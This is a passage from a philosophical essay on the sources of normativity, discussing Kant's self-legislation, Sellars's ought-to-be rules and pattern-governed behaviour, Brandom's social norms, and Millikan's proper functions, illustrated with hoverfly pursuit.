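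A patient is determined to get rid of an infection. She knows that only the antibiotics in her cupboard will cure it, but she leaves them there because they taste foul. She still has her aim and is right about the medicine, but she fails by a standard that applies to her because of what she herself has resolved to do.

An archer who aims well but loses the arrow to a gust of wind has not broken a hypothetical imperative, because he took the means that were in his control. So even for human beings, missing a target is not the same as violating a norm of this kind. A cat that leaps at a bird and falls short, a thermostat whose stuck sensor lets the room go cold, and a honeybee whose dance sends the hive to an empty field all miss their targets. None of them has willed an end and then neglected the means, so none has broken a hypothetical imperative.

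It is harder to tell whether some animals are subject to imperatives. A crow may bend a wire into a hook to pull food out of a tube, which looks very much like taking a means to an end. On Kant's account, to be subject to an imperative, the crow must also be able to see that the wire needs bending and still fail to bend it, like the patient who leaves her pills in the cupboard. A crow that leaves the wire straight may not have seen what to do, and it is difficult to think of an observation that would distinguish the two cases.

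### Giving oneself the law

The patient's standard depends on an end she happens to have. In Kant's strictest sense, a being has a norm of its own through self-legislation, or autonomy, when it is bound by a law because its own reason gives that law.

Kant reaches this idea by asking why earlier moral theories failed. Earlier philosophers saw that duty binds people to laws, but they did not look for the source of those laws in the will of the people bound. People obey a law from any other source only if some interest moves them to. "Keep your promises or God will punish you" moves only those who want to avoid punishment, so it is in effect a hypothetical imperative. Kant concludes that an unconditional duty is possible only if the will subject to the law can also regard itself as the law's author. He calls it heteronomy when the law comes from any other source.

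For Kant, having a stake in a law cannot make it one's own. If I keep a promise only because I would suffer by breaking it, I am obeying the law for the sake of something else, even though the loss would be mine. Likewise, an antelope that cannot find water stands to lose its life, but on this view that stake does not make the standard the antelope's own.

Self-legislation is also very different from choosing whatever norm one likes. A maxim is the principle on which a person actually acts, and Kant's test is whether she can will that her maxim become a universal law. In one of his examples, a man who needs money considers borrowing it on a promise to repay that he knows he won't keep. If everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them and his own would get him nothing, so he cannot will his maxim as a universal law. He can only want other people to follow the rule while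 he makes an exception for himself, which Kant thinks is what we generally want when we do wrong.

The political language probably reflects Kant's work on political theory at the time. Kleingeld points out that Kant was teaching a course on legal and political theory in 1784, in the same months that he was writing the *Groundwork*, and finds several parallels between Kant's account of just legislation and his moral theory. A citizen who helps to make the tax laws must pay the taxes too. His share in making the law does not entitle him to a private law under which he pays nothing.

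### The paradox of self-legislation

Suppose the borrower asks why he should adopt the test of universal law. If he has a reason to adopt it, that reason existed before he gave himself any law, so he did not give it to himself. If he has no reason, his choice is arbitrary, and he could just as well have adopted another test or none. Critics in the tradition of Hegel call this the Kantian paradox.

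O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, divides the problem into two questions, why we should legislate for ourselves at all and how we should do it. If the reason to legislate came from an earlier act of self-legislation, that act would need a reason too, and so on without end. Sellars later found a similar regress in the idea of following rules. Bertea (2023), in *Is the autonomy of the will a paradoxical idea?*, adds that whoever can make a law can presumably repeal it. A smoker who forbids himself cigarettes but lifts the ban at every craving is not really under a ban, yet if he cannot lift it, he does not seem to be in charge.

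A common reply is that the "self" in self-legislation is practical reason, which all rational beings share, rather than an individual with cravings. Some Kantians add that we give the law its authority but not its content. This answers the smoker example, because the smoker cannot repeal reason. But as Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019) observe in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, the more impersonal and timeless the lawgiving becomes, the harder it is to understand it as something that anyone does. Allen Wood, whose view they discuss, accepts this and treats self-legislation as only a way of regarding a law whose authority does not depend on anything we do. But this makes the central idea of Kant's ethics close to a figure of speech.

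Kleingeld and Willaschek deny that Kant clearly claimed that we legislate the supreme principle of morality. They distinguish this principle, the Moral Law, from the many particular moral laws, such as the law against lying. When Kant writes that we should act as if we were giving universal laws, they take him to mean particular laws and to be describing a thought experiment for testing our maxims. On their reading, the Moral Law, which requires this test, is a basic principle of practical reason, and nothing deeper grounds it. They compare it to the laws of logic, which Kant does not seem to think anyone legislated.

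This reading removes the paradox more cleanly than the others, and Kant's repeated use of "as if" and "regard" supports it. Other passages fit it less easily. In one, Kant says that a person who does her duty has dignity because she gives the moral law to which she is subject, and Kleingeld and Willaschek have to take "the moral law" there to mean any particular moral law. Baiasu (2023) notes in *How Far Do We Self-legislate?* that the principle of autonomy gradually disappeared from Kant's later writings. This gives their reading some indirect support, because the disappearance would be strange if the authority of morality had depended on that principle.

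A drawback of their reading is that we can say nothing more to the borrower when he asks why the Moral Law binds him. Kant accepted this. He thought that the law neither allows nor needs a justification, because we become aware of its authority as soon as we start to deliberate. But the most fundamental norm is then one that nobody gave, and it belongs to us only because it is part of the reason we use in deliberating.

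Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, tries to give the borrower a fuller answer by arguing that the law is constitutive of willing, so that nobody can will anything without being committed to it. As O'Shea sets it out, the argument begins with self-consciousness. We notice our impulses and can ask whether to act on them, and we need a principle to decide. A principle from outside would give us no reason to accept it, so the principle must be our own. In practice we rely on conceptions of ourselves, such as being a brother, a vegetarian or a philosopher. We could abandon any one of these, but if we abandoned them all we would have no reason to do anything. We need reasons because we are rational agents. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts for any reason is already committed to valuing rational agency.

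If this works, it avoids both sides of the paradox. A chess player did not decide that bishops move diagonally, but the rule is not imposed on her game from outside either, because someone who ignores it is not playing chess. She can stop playing, whereas Korsgaard holds that we cannot stop having to act. The borrower may still ask why being unable to escape something should give its rules authority over him. A prisoner who cannot escape can still doubt that the prison's rules deserve his obedience. Kleingeld and Willaschek make the related point that our becoming aware of the Moral Law when we deliberate does not show that deliberation makes it valid.

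A constitutive law is also difficult to break. If willing requires following the law, then the borrower who makes the false promise has apparently not willed anything, and it is hard to see what we could blame him for. Bertea, who defends a view derived from Korsgaard's, leaves room for saying that the borrower is a defective agent but still an agent, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. This seems the best answer, but it depends on a substantial theory of what a good specimen of an agent is. Bertea acknowledges that the solution to the paradox depends on a controversial view of agency, and does not defend that view independently.

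O'Shea's main objection is that Korsgaard's principle settles too little. It may rule out being a swindler, but it does not determine whether a woman should put her music or her friendships first when both are morally permissible. Beyond consistency, she has little basis for choosing except her existing preferences, so much of her life is governed by the arbitrariness that the theory was meant to exclude. This is a serious problem for a theory of all practical reasons, but it matters less to Kant's claim about morality, since a law can bind us without deciding everything we do.

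Sharon Street, who draws on Hume rather than Kant, accepts the arbitrariness. On her view, what we have reason to do depends on our own judgements, and the main constraint is that they be consistent. So nobody can, for example, require herself always to maximise profit and also never to profit from unsafe working conditions. But a swindler whose judgements are consistent breaks no norm of his own, so Street gives up the distinction between self-legislation and choosing whatever norm one likes.

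O'Shea prefers to give up the idea that we make the law. Drawing on Christian Wolff, a German philosopher of the generation before Kant, O'Shea argues that we can take a law that already has authority and make it ours. A child may stop lying because her parents tell her to, and years later come to see for herself why lying is wrong. She did not invent the rule, but she no longer follows it because someone told her to. Kant would worry that a law with its source outside her will can move her only through some further interest, such as a wish for approval. That worry seems misplaced when she avoids lying because she understands why it is wrong.

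## Sellars: standards that rest on concept users

A child who comes to see for herself why lying is wrong can already talk, and talking has rules too. She had to learn the rules of talking before anyone could explain the rule against lying to her. Sellars starts his account of norms by asking how she could have learned them.

### The regress of rules

Sellars raised the question in "Some Reflections on Language Games", an essay of 1954 that he expanded in 1963, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that if obeying rules were the only way to learn a language, nobody could ever have learned one. This is a problem for a view that seems plausible, that because speaking a language means using its words according to rules, learning one means learning to obey those rules. To obey a rule, rather than do what it requires by luck, a person has to understand it. Anyone who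 understands the rule "Call red things 'red'" already has a metalanguage, a language for talking about another language, in which to talk about the word "red". The metalanguage has rules as well, so learning it would require a further language in which to understand those, and so on.

An English speaker who learns French from a grammar book avoids the problem because she reads the rules in English. A baby has no earlier language in which to understand rules. Supposing that it thinks in an inner language before it speaks would raise the same problem again, because a thought that something is red can be mistaken just as a remark can, so the inner language would have standards too. If the baby can meet those standards without first understanding them, it could perhaps do the same with the standards for speech.

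Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, connects the idea that thought lies behind language with the assumption that everything we say is an action. Some thoughts aren't actions. A woman who hears a noise can decide to look in the next room, but she can't decide to think there is a burglar there. If all speech were action, thoughts like this would have to occur outside language, and words would only express them. Sellars instead treats the most basic kind of speech as thinking out loud, which people don't decide to do, just as they don't decide to notice a burglar.

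### The bees' dance

In the 1954 essay, Sellars used honeybees to argue that a speaker's words can fit the rules of her language without her intending to follow those rules and without the fit being a coincidence. The regress seems to leave only intention and coincidence as explanations.

When a foraging bee dances on the comb, each turn and waggle contributes to a pattern that directs other bees to food. The bee does not intend the pattern, but it is not a coincidence. Some of the bee's ancestors had nervous systems wired to produce such a dance, and the wiring spread because it helped them survive. The bee now makes each turn because of that turn's place in the whole dance, even though it has no idea of the whole. The first bees with this wiring also made turns that formed a dance, but they did not yet make them because the turns formed one.

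Sellars calls such behaviour pattern-governed. In the 1974 paper he defines it as behaviour that shows a pattern because tendencies to fit the pattern have been reinforced and tendencies to depart from it extinguished, and not because whoever behaves that way intends the pattern. Natural selection or parents can do the reinforcing. A two-year-old says "red" when she sees a tomato because her parents smiled when she got it right and corrected her when she didn't. She can therefore fit the rules for "red" without understanding any of them.

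In the 1954 essay, Sellars described rule-obeying behaviour as containing both a game and a metagame, in which the players deal with the rules of the first game. A boy whose father has rewarded him for moving bishops diagonally plays a kind of chess, but he does not yet obey its rules. He plays the metagame too when he can object that a bishop may not move straight ahead and can stop himself from making that move for the same reason. This does not restart the regress, because he can learn the metagame by training, as he learned the game.

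Even an adult's thinking does not consist entirely of obeying rules. Sellars compares two men who both arrive at "No non-mortals are men". Jones infers it directly from "All men are mortal". Smith reasons that he is entitled to state "All men are mortal", concludes that he is therefore entitled to state "No non-mortals are men", and then states it. Sellars counts only Jones as inferring one sentence from the other, since Smith's reasoning is about what he may say. But Smith also has to infer the second entitlement from the first. If every such inference required consulting a further rule, he would never finish, so at some point he has to infer directly, as Jones does.

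### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

Parents, unlike natural selection, have a standard in mind when they correct a child. Sellars (1969) distinguished two kinds of rule in *Language as thought and as communication* to describe the child's relation to that standard. An ought-to-do specifies what an agent ought to do in certain circumstances, while an ought-to-be specifies how something ought to be, whether or not that thing can grasp the rule. O'Shea (2018) explains in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* that Sellars also called them rules of action and rules of criticism, respectively.

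Giromini's *Deberes de ser* (2023; Spanish for "ought-to-be's") collects three of Sellars's examples. Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, people ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved, and a child learning English ought to say "red" in the presence of red things. All three have the form "X ought to be in a certain state when such and such is the case", where X can be a thing or a person.

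The chimes meet the standard if they strike at the right times, even though they have no concept of striking or of a quarter hour. But Sellars holds that every ought-to-be implies an ought-to-do. If the chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, then, other things being equal, someone ought to see to it that they do. This second rule applies to a clockmaker or an owner, and it requires concepts, because a person can't set out to make a clock mark a quarter hour without knowing what one is.

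Giromini describes the result as a division of labour, in which the thing that has to meet a standard need not be the one responsible for making sure it does. When a clock's chimes are late, they are incorrect, but any blame belongs to the person who was supposed to maintain the clock. Similarly, when a toddler calls a tomato "blue", the word is wrong, but her parents are responsible for correcting it. We can therefore judge her words by the rules of English without assuming that she knows them.

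Ought-to-be's apply to sophisticated beings as well as simple things, as the example of sympathy shows. A man at a funeral has every concept he needs, but sympathy is something that comes over him, not an action, so the rule that he ought to feel it is an ought-to-be. If he feels nothing, the corresponding ought-to-do also applies to him. He can try to become a person who responds differently, perhaps by thinking about what the widow has lost. He is then both the one who has to fit the standard and the one responsible for it.

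### Does the clock borrow its standard?

These claims support an argument that the clock's standard depends on concept users. If the chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, someone ought to see to it that they do. Only beings with the relevant concepts can have such an obligation. Without such beings, nobody would have it, and it would not be true that the chimes ought to strike. The same reasoning applies to a trained animal. A guide dog ought to stop at the kerb, but it has no concept of a traffic accident, and the standard for its behaviour depends on what its trainers ought to bring about.

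The argument shows that the standard for the clock could not hold unless some concept user ought to do something, but not that the standard comes from what concept users ought to do. If twelve is the right answer to a sum, then teachers ought to mark it right, but it doesn't follow that twelve is right because of what teachers ought to do. To show that the clock's standard does come from concept users, we need a reason to think that the clock is unlike the sum in this respect.

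Giromini corrects Sellars with the example of a broken clock. Suppose a repairer takes on the clock for a known swindler who will never pay. The repairer has no good reason to make it strike, but if he manages it, the clock is working correctly. A second repairer has an honest customer and good reason to succeed, but he cannot fix his clock, so it is still wrong. The correctness of the chimes therefore does not depend on whether anyone's plan to fix them is a good one. Giromini concludes that the ought-to-be implies only an intention to make the clock strike, together with the commitment, which comes with any intention, to make things as one means them to be.

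On this view, the intention also creates the standard. Rain and erosion scatter stones in a stream, and no arrangement of them is right or wrong. When some walkers decide to use the stones as a path across, a gap that is too wide becomes a defect. Before that, comparing the actual arrangement with a possible one would only have described a difference. This explains why the clock is unlike the sum. A clock could not fail to mark the hours until somebody wanted them marked, but seven and five make twelve regardless of what anybody wants.

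The explanation works well for clocks and guide dogs, but less well for things that people did not make or train. Giromini concludes that we cannot evaluate anything in which we could not possibly intervene. But palaeontologists have found dinosaur bones with signs of infection, and they call the animals diseased, although nobody ever ought to have treated them and nobody can now. A follower of Sellars could say, as Kant would of a sick elm, that the palaeontologist applies one of our standards to the bone. But it is hard to find the intention that would create such a standard, since a palaeontologist need not wish that any dinosaur had been healthier.

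Tracing the clock's standard to people raises the question of what binds the people. Sellars answers that their shared intentions do. In *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism*, Klemick explains that Sellars analyses moral "ought"-statements as expressions of collective intentions, which derive from a collective commitment to the general welfare. Giromini illustrates how shared intentions bind people with the example of Paula, who writes down every day how she feels. If she does so because her therapy requires it, she can drop the therapy and stop. If she does so as a member of a group of writers carrying out an experiment together, she can't drop the group's intention and still count as a member. "We will do this" thus has an authority over her that "I will do this" lacks. This is the nearest Sellars comes to self-legislation, though his lawgiver is a "we" to which each person belongs.

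### From trainee to trainer

So far the child seems to be in the same position as the clock. Her parents reason that children ought to say "red" when they see red things, so they ought to do whatever is likely to bring this about. As Sellars puts it, trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey the corresponding ought-to-do's. The rule helps explain why she says "red", but only because her parents had it in mind.

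Unlike the clock, the child goes on to learn how words function. At first, Sellars writes, her noises are words only "by courtesy and anticipation". They become words as she learns three kinds of pattern. She learns to respond to things with words, as when she sees a tomato and says "This is red", to move from some sentences to others, as in "Lightning, so shortly thunder", and to move from words to deeds, as when she says "I will now raise my hand" and then raises it. Sellars adds that the combinations she learns to avoid matter even more. If she could calmly say "It is raining and it is not raining" when the weather mattered, we would have to doubt that she was saying anything about rain.

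A parrot that squawks "That's red" at every tomato has learned only part of the first kind of pattern. In an example of Brandom's that O'Shea quotes, the parrot does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green" or as following from "That's scarlet". Sellars made the same contrast in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). He wrote that to say someone knows something is to place her state of mind in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe it. The child enters that space when she can answer someone who asks how she knows that the tomato is red by saying that she is looking at it in good light.

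She also learns to talk about language. She can say that her brother used the wrong word, work out what she should have said, and resolve to say it next time. Sellars writes that by then she can train and criticise other speakers and even herself, and can devise new standards for reshaping her language. In his view, a learner gropes towards all these abilities at once and comes to master them together. He therefore warns against picturing them as a layer cake, with words for things at the bottom and words about words on top.

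Suppose a girl's grandfather taught her to call whales fish. At school she learns that whales breathe air and suckle their young, so she stops calling them fish and corrects her grandfather. The standard she now applies differs from the one he taught her, and he never intended her to apply it to him. By the test of source, most of her norms still come from other people. But she can notice when she breaks them and give reasons for keeping or changing them, so they are her own in the sense of endorsement.

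We might object that her criticisms are also products of training, since her teachers rewarded her for making them. Sellars can accept this, because Jones's inference also came from training and is still an inference. The girl differs from the guide dog because her training gave her the means to question what it taught her. This does not settle whether a language model trained by people could come to be in the same position as the girl.

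Gauker (2025) raises a more basic difficulty, that Sellars never clearly explains the moves and transitions on which his theory of meaning depends. If a move is just a noise that tends to follow another noise, the theory describes regularities, not norms. But if it is an assertion or an inference, the theory seems to assume the meaning it was supposed to explain. Sellars wanted both descriptions to be true of the same events, and much of the disagreement among his successors is about whether they can be.

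### Natural map-makers

The bees raise a problem for the borrowing argument. A bee whose dance sends the hive to an empty field seems to have made a mistake. If the dance ought to have pointed to the food, then by Sellars's principle someone ought to have made sure that it did. Today that someone might be a beekeeper, but bees danced for millions of years before there were beekeepers. So either a misleading dance was not a failure then, or some standards do not imply that anyone ought to do anything.

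In *Mental events*, a late paper, Sellars (1981) came close to accepting the second possibility. He proposed that a state of an organism represents something only as part of a system of dispositions by which the organism makes maps of itself in its environment and locates its own behaviour on them (§56). He added that natural selection can produce such map-makers, as it has with bees, and that humans are undoubtedly born with a primitive system of this kind too (§57). He distinguished "Aristotelian" systems, which use logic, from "Humean" ones, which do not. O'Shea places animals in the Humean group. A dog that has often been fed after hearing a cupboard open may come to expect food at the sound without having any counterpart of "not" or "all", but a person needs such counterparts to think "There is no food in any of the cupboards".

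Sellars also allowed that a creature could have an innate ability to be aware of something as something before it had any language. This seems to contradict his 1956 claim that all awareness of sorts is "a linguistic affair". O'Shea (2012), in *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, removes the apparent contradiction by distinguishing two kinds of normative space. One is the space of reasons, in which people justify what they say. The other is created by natural selection, and in it an animal's states can function correctly or incorrectly even though the animal can't justify anything. Both are involved when an adult sees a red cube on a table. She judges that it is a red cube, and this judgement can support or conflict with her other beliefs. She also has a sensory state that evolution shaped to track coloured shapes, which can be accurate or inaccurate. A bee has only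 something like this sensory state.

Brandom doubts that Sellars meant this. O'Shea reports that in a 2009 seminar at Pittsburgh, Brandom pointed out that Sellars describes animal representation mainly in terms of associations and tendencies. These could explain what causes an animal's states and what those states cause, but not what the states are supposed to do. O'Shea answers that Sellars did distinguish correct from incorrect representation in animals, and explained the difference by the wider patterns that an animal's behaviour belongs to, some of which exist because of natural selection.

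The passage about bees does not settle the matter, because it explains where map-makers come from, and a thing's origin need not set a standard for it, as the scattered stones in the stream show. But Sellars still needed a source for the standard. A dance that points forty degrees away from the clover may point at a shed, and if we know only the dance's causes and effects, we could just as well call it an accurate map to the shed. To call it wrong, we have to be able to say that it was supposed to match the location of the food. In Sellars's account, only natural selection could supply that standard for a creature that nobody trained. So Brandom may be right about how much Sellars claimed, but O'Shea's reading gives Sellars the better theory. That reading also limits the borrowing argument to things that people make, train or use.

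### Norms all the way down

Brandom develops Sellars in the opposite direction and explains norms by how people hold one another to account. The simplest theory of this kind is that a community has a norm when its members are disposed to punish anyone who departs from it. In the 1994 book *Making It Explicit*, Brandom imagines people who may enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf, and who beat intruders with sticks. On the simple theory, the rule about the hut is just the disposition to beat people who break it.

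If a guard who is half asleep beats a man who did show his leaf, the guard has done something wrong and the man has not. The theory cannot allow for this if being wrong is just being liable to a beating. Counting only what most villagers would do does not help, because on a dark evening most of them might mistake the right leaf for another. The villagers who punish can themselves act correctly or incorrectly, like the people in Brandom's argument about crying "wolf". A disposition is only a fact about what someone would do, so a disposition to punish cannot by itself settle what people ought to punish.

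Instead of beating an offender, the villagers might forbid him to attend the weekly festival. This penalty is a change in what he is allowed to do, so we can't describe it without using another norm. If he attends anyway, they might withdraw another permission. Brandom writes that, on this model, it could be "norms all the way down", with no level at which mere dispositions take over. O'Shea notes that the passage says only that a community could be like this, although the wider context suggests that Brandom thinks ours is.

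In the regress with which Sellars began, a learner has to master one language before she can start on the next, so she never starts. Brandom's regress is different because, although each assessment is open to a further one, the further one need not happen first, or at all. Similarly, a dictionary defines every word using other words, which is no problem for readers who already speak the language, although nobody could learn a first language from it.

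Brandom concludes that only communities have original, as opposed to derived, intentionality. A person's words can be wrong because other people can hold her to commitments she does not realise she has made. The majority can be wrong too, since each member assesses the others and nobody has the final say. Bees do not assess one another in this way, so on Brandom's view their dances are about food only because we interpret them that way.

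The claim about communities has weaker support than the claim about dispositions. Suppose a man who has lived alone since infancy cuts a notch in a stick every evening. The full moon arrives when he has one notch fewer than last time, so he decides that he must have missed an evening and adds a notch. He seems to have found a mistake with nobody there to assess him. Brandom could reply that adding a notch is just one more thing he is disposed to do, and might itself be mistaken. But the same is true of whatever a second person would do. Other people are better placed to catch some of his errors, but it is not clear why he could not make errors without them.

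### A first community

In Sellars's account, every child is trained by people who already speak, and who were themselves trained by speakers. But the first speakers cannot have learned from people obeying ought-to-do's, because nobody yet had the concepts that an ought-to-do requires. Brandom's account faces a similar difficulty, because the first people to assess one another could do so correctly only if they were already answerable to norms.

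Brandom does not try to explain how language began. O'Shea reports that *Making It Explicit* only assures readers that the abilities involved are not mysterious. They are built from dispositions to respond differently to different things. A creature needs only a capacity to conform to regularities to enter the game of giving reasons. But Brandom denies that a list of such dispositions, however long, could mean the same as a description of people giving reasons.

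If norms began gradually, part of the problem disappears. Latin turned into French, but no French-speaking child ever had parents who spoke only Latin. Similarly, there need not have been a first speaker whose parents had no norms at all. The bees suggest how the earliest stages might have gone. Some of our ancestors may have happened to make one cry at leopards and another at snakes. If the cries helped them to survive, and the young picked them up from their elders, their descendants would eventually have made each cry because of its place in the pattern. Their behaviour would then have been pattern-governed without any trainer who grasped the pattern.

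This would explain how the behaviour arose, but not how anyone came to be bound by a rule. Sellars thought both explanations could apply to the same events. In his view, norms are logically irreducible, since no description of what people do is equivalent to a statement of what they ought to do. But they are causally reducible, since science could explain everything people do when they adopt and enforce norms. Millikan illustrates the distinction with the sentence "'Rot' means red". An anthropologist could describe all the training and habits of German speakers that make the sentence true without telling anyone how to use the word. The sentence itself is meant to get an English speaker to use "rot" as she already uses "red". O'Shea thinks this approach is coherent but calls it unfinished.

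This account still has to explain how people follow their most basic rules. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit asks how we judge correctly that something is crimson or smooth when we have no other words to define those properties. If we could follow a rule only by using a definition, we would need further rules for the words in that definition, and the definitions have to stop somewhere. A first community would have had no definitions, so its members would have had to follow all their rules without them.

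Brandom faces a harder choice about whether the early cries could be right or wrong without us. If they could be right or wrong only because we now interpret the people who made them as having norms, then those people's intentionality was derived from ours, and they were not the first community with intentionality of their own. If the cries could be right or wrong without us, then something about those people made it so, and at the start it can't have been that they were already assessing one another correctly. Brandom's theory allows for a first community in history, but it does not explain what gave that community its norms.

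Millikan thinks Sellars's treatment of linguistic rules has a flaw at about this point. She agrees with Brandom that dispositions alone do not supply a standard of correctness, but she looks for that standard in what natural selection preserved the dispositions for. If she is right, a cry of "leopard" when no leopard was there could have been a mistake long before anyone could object to it.

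## Millikan: standards fixed by natural selection

Millikan calls the effect that led selection to preserve a thing its "proper function". She introduced the term in her first book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and gave a shorter definition in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). She also defended the definition's most disputed feature there, that a thing's function depends on its history and not on what it can do now.

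### Copying and the causal "because"

A woman's heart is copied from her ancestors' hearts indirectly, through genes. She has copies of her ancestors' genes, and those genes build hearts much like theirs. Her ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept her ancestors alive long enough to pass on the genes. This is part of the reason she has a heart, so pumping blood is a proper function of her heart.

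The "because" in this account refers to ordinary causes in the past. In an earlier theory of functions, Larry Wright had said, in the present tense, that an organ is there because it does a certain thing. Millikan objects that Wright never explains how one present fact can cause another. Kant met a similar difficulty with the elm's vessels and could resolve it only by supposing that an idea of the whole tree came first, whereas Millikan's definition appeals to the vessels of earlier elms.

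The causal "because" also separates a heart's function from its other effects. Hearts have always made a thumping noise, but the noise did not help anyone's ancestors reproduce, so thumping is not a heart's function. In *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, Matthen credits Millikan with seeing that copying makes functions historical, and notes that not everyone accepts this result.

### A heart that cannot pump

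Suppose a baby's heart is so malformed that it cannot pump. The baby still inherited its genes from people whose hearts pumped, and that pumping helps explain why the baby has a heart at all. So the heart is for pumping, and it is defective because it cannot pump.

Robert Cummins's theory, which defines functions only by what parts can do now, has trouble with this case. He takes a part's function to be what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Clouds, for example, have the function of making rain in the cycle that keeps soil moist. Millikan thinks this is a good account of how parts work within a system. But a part has a function of Cummins's kind only if it can perform it, so the baby's heart, which cannot pump, would have no pumping function to fail at.

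Looking like hearts that pump is not what makes the baby's heart a heart, because resemblance is neither sufficient nor necessary for being a thing of a given kind. A piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar, and scratches that a glacier left on a rock are not the word "green", even if they look like it. A tin-opener that works on a completely new principle is still a tin-opener, even if it looks like no earlier one.

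The definition allows borderline cases. If the baby's development had gone so badly that its chest held only a knot of muscle, it might be unclear whether this was a failed heart or not a heart at all. Millikan accepts such vagueness but attributes it to a partial failure of the process that built the organ, and an organ's inability to do its job never makes it unclear what the job is.

The definition also explains why the function of sperm is to reach eggs, even though nearly all of them fail. Only the sperm that reached eggs left descendants, so only their success explains why sperm have tails today.

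Even a healthy organ performs its function only in certain conditions. A mouse runs from a cat, but not under water or just after eating cyanide, and we don't conclude that its instinct to escape is defective. If we say that the instinct has to work only in normal conditions, we have to define those conditions. They can't be the conditions that mice are usually in. Millikan points out that if someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, outer space would be the usual condition for mice, and the remaining mouse's main disposition in that condition would be to explode. Normal conditions also can't be the best conditions for mice, because those would include a world without cats.

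Millikan again appeals to history. Normal conditions, which she writes with a capital N in her 1984 book, are those we have to mention to explain how a thing's ancestors performed its function. For a mouse's escape, they include air to breathe. If one heart stops because it is malformed and another because its owner has fallen through the ice, only the malformed heart is therefore defective.

### New functions from old ones

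So far, the definition covers only effects that ancestors had. Suppose a chameleon sits on a mauve cushion and turns a shade that no chameleon has been before. No ancestor escaped a predator by being that colour, but the colour still seems to be there for a reason.

Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains how the 1984 book deals with this case. The mechanism that rearranges a chameleon's pigments has a relational function, because selection favoured it for matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on, rather than for producing any particular colour. Once the chameleon is on the cushion, the mechanism has the more specific function of turning the skin mauve. Millikan calls this an adapted function, because the mechanism has adapted to the cushion. The mauve skin in turn has the function of hiding the chameleon, which is a derived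 proper function because it comes from the mechanism that produced the skin. If dim light makes the skin come out brown instead, the skin still has the function of hiding the animal but performs it badly. Real chameleons may change colour partly or mainly to signal to one another, as Roloff notes, but the example works the same way.

Learning works in a similar way. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Millikan describes how rats that fall ill within a few hours of eating something later refuse anything that tastes the same, but not food that only looks the same or was in the same place. Rats therefore seem to have an inborn mechanism for following the rule "If you fall ill after eating something, don't eat anything with that taste again." A rat that falls ill after eating soap then has the biological purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat had eaten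 soap before.

The new purpose may harm the rat. Suppose an infection made the rat ill and the last thing it ate was corn. It then acquires the purpose of avoiding corn, and it may starve with corn in front of it. The rule against corn is the rat's own by the test of source, since nobody else supplied it, but the rat would be better off breaking it.

A learned purpose does not have to be natural in the everyday sense either. Millikan holds that a circus poodle on a bicycle makes the audience laugh only by accident but balances on purpose, because it learned to balance through the same mechanisms dogs have always used to learn how to get their dinner.

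Justin Garson doubts that derived functions extend as far as human thought. No mechanism evolved to make people respond to microwave ovens or communism, and Garson finds it inelegant to deny such novelties direct functions and then grant them derived ones. Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing to the theory, because anyone who accepts that the chameleon's mechanism has a relational function has already accepted them. A mechanism for forming concepts could have the relational function of producing a concept of whatever a person has just come across. A girl who hears about democracy for the first time would then acquire a concept whose function is to collect information about democracy. Roloff is right about the logic, but whether human brains contain such a flexible mechanism is a question for psychology, and Roloff argues only that it is plausible.

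Garson proposes instead that selection can create functions without copying. A connection in the brain could have a function because it lasted while others disappeared. This idea may matter for trained networks too.

On Millikan's account, tools can get functions in two ways. An intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, so even a tin-opener that never works can derive a function from its inventor's intention. If people kept copying screwdrivers because they drove screws, then a screwdriver also has a function in the way that a heart does.

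The two functions can differ. Suppose a smith makes copper bracelets to cure rheumatism. They cure nobody, but other smiths copy them because people like how they look. If a later smith who believes in the cure makes one, his intention gives it the function of curing rheumatism, which it fails to do, and the history of copying gives it the function of decoration, which it performs. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues that it is a fatal mistake to derive an artefact's function from its maker's intentions. Millikan need not choose between intention and history, because she allows one thing to have several functions. But both of the bracelet's functions depend on what people wanted, so neither is its own by the test of source.

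### The hoverfly's turn

Millikan's most detailed example of a rule fixed by selection is how male hoverflies chase females. Males spend much of the day hovering in one spot and dart after almost anything that passes, including pebbles and distant birds. To chase a target, a male turns away from it and accelerates in a straight line that should meet its path.

This works because female hoverflies are so alike. According to the biologists Collett and Land, whose study Millikan uses, a male first sees a female at about 0.7 metres because females are all about the same size. She cruises at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. If she is flying straight at him, his best option is to set off in the direction she is going. On these figures, she passes him after about a tenth of a second, and he catches up with her after about four-tenths.

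If she is not flying straight at him, her image moves across his retina, and he has to allow for that. The rule is:

turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

The angle is the image's distance from the centre of his retina in degrees, and the angular velocity is its speed in degrees per second. Both are positive to the right. If the image is 60 degrees to the right and moving rightward at 100 degrees per second, he should turn 130 degrees to the left, since 60 − 10 − 180 = −130. (Adding 180 instead gives a turn of 230 degrees to the right, which leaves him facing the same way.) If the image were moving leftward at the same speed, he should turn 110 degrees to the left.

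Millikan chose this example because the fly is very unlikely to represent the rule. It has a mechanism that produces turns of the right size, and it has that mechanism because such turns brought its ancestors to females.

Other rules fit the ancestors' behaviour equally well. Suppose no male had ever seen a female's image move rightward at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Millikan's "quoverfly rule" agrees with the hoverfly rule at every other speed, but in that range it permits the fly to do nothing. Every successful chase in the history of the species fits both rules. They first conflict when a male sees an image 60 degrees to his right, moving rightward at 505 degrees per second. Under the hoverfly rule he must turn 170.5 degrees to the left, while under the quoverfly rule he may stay where he is.

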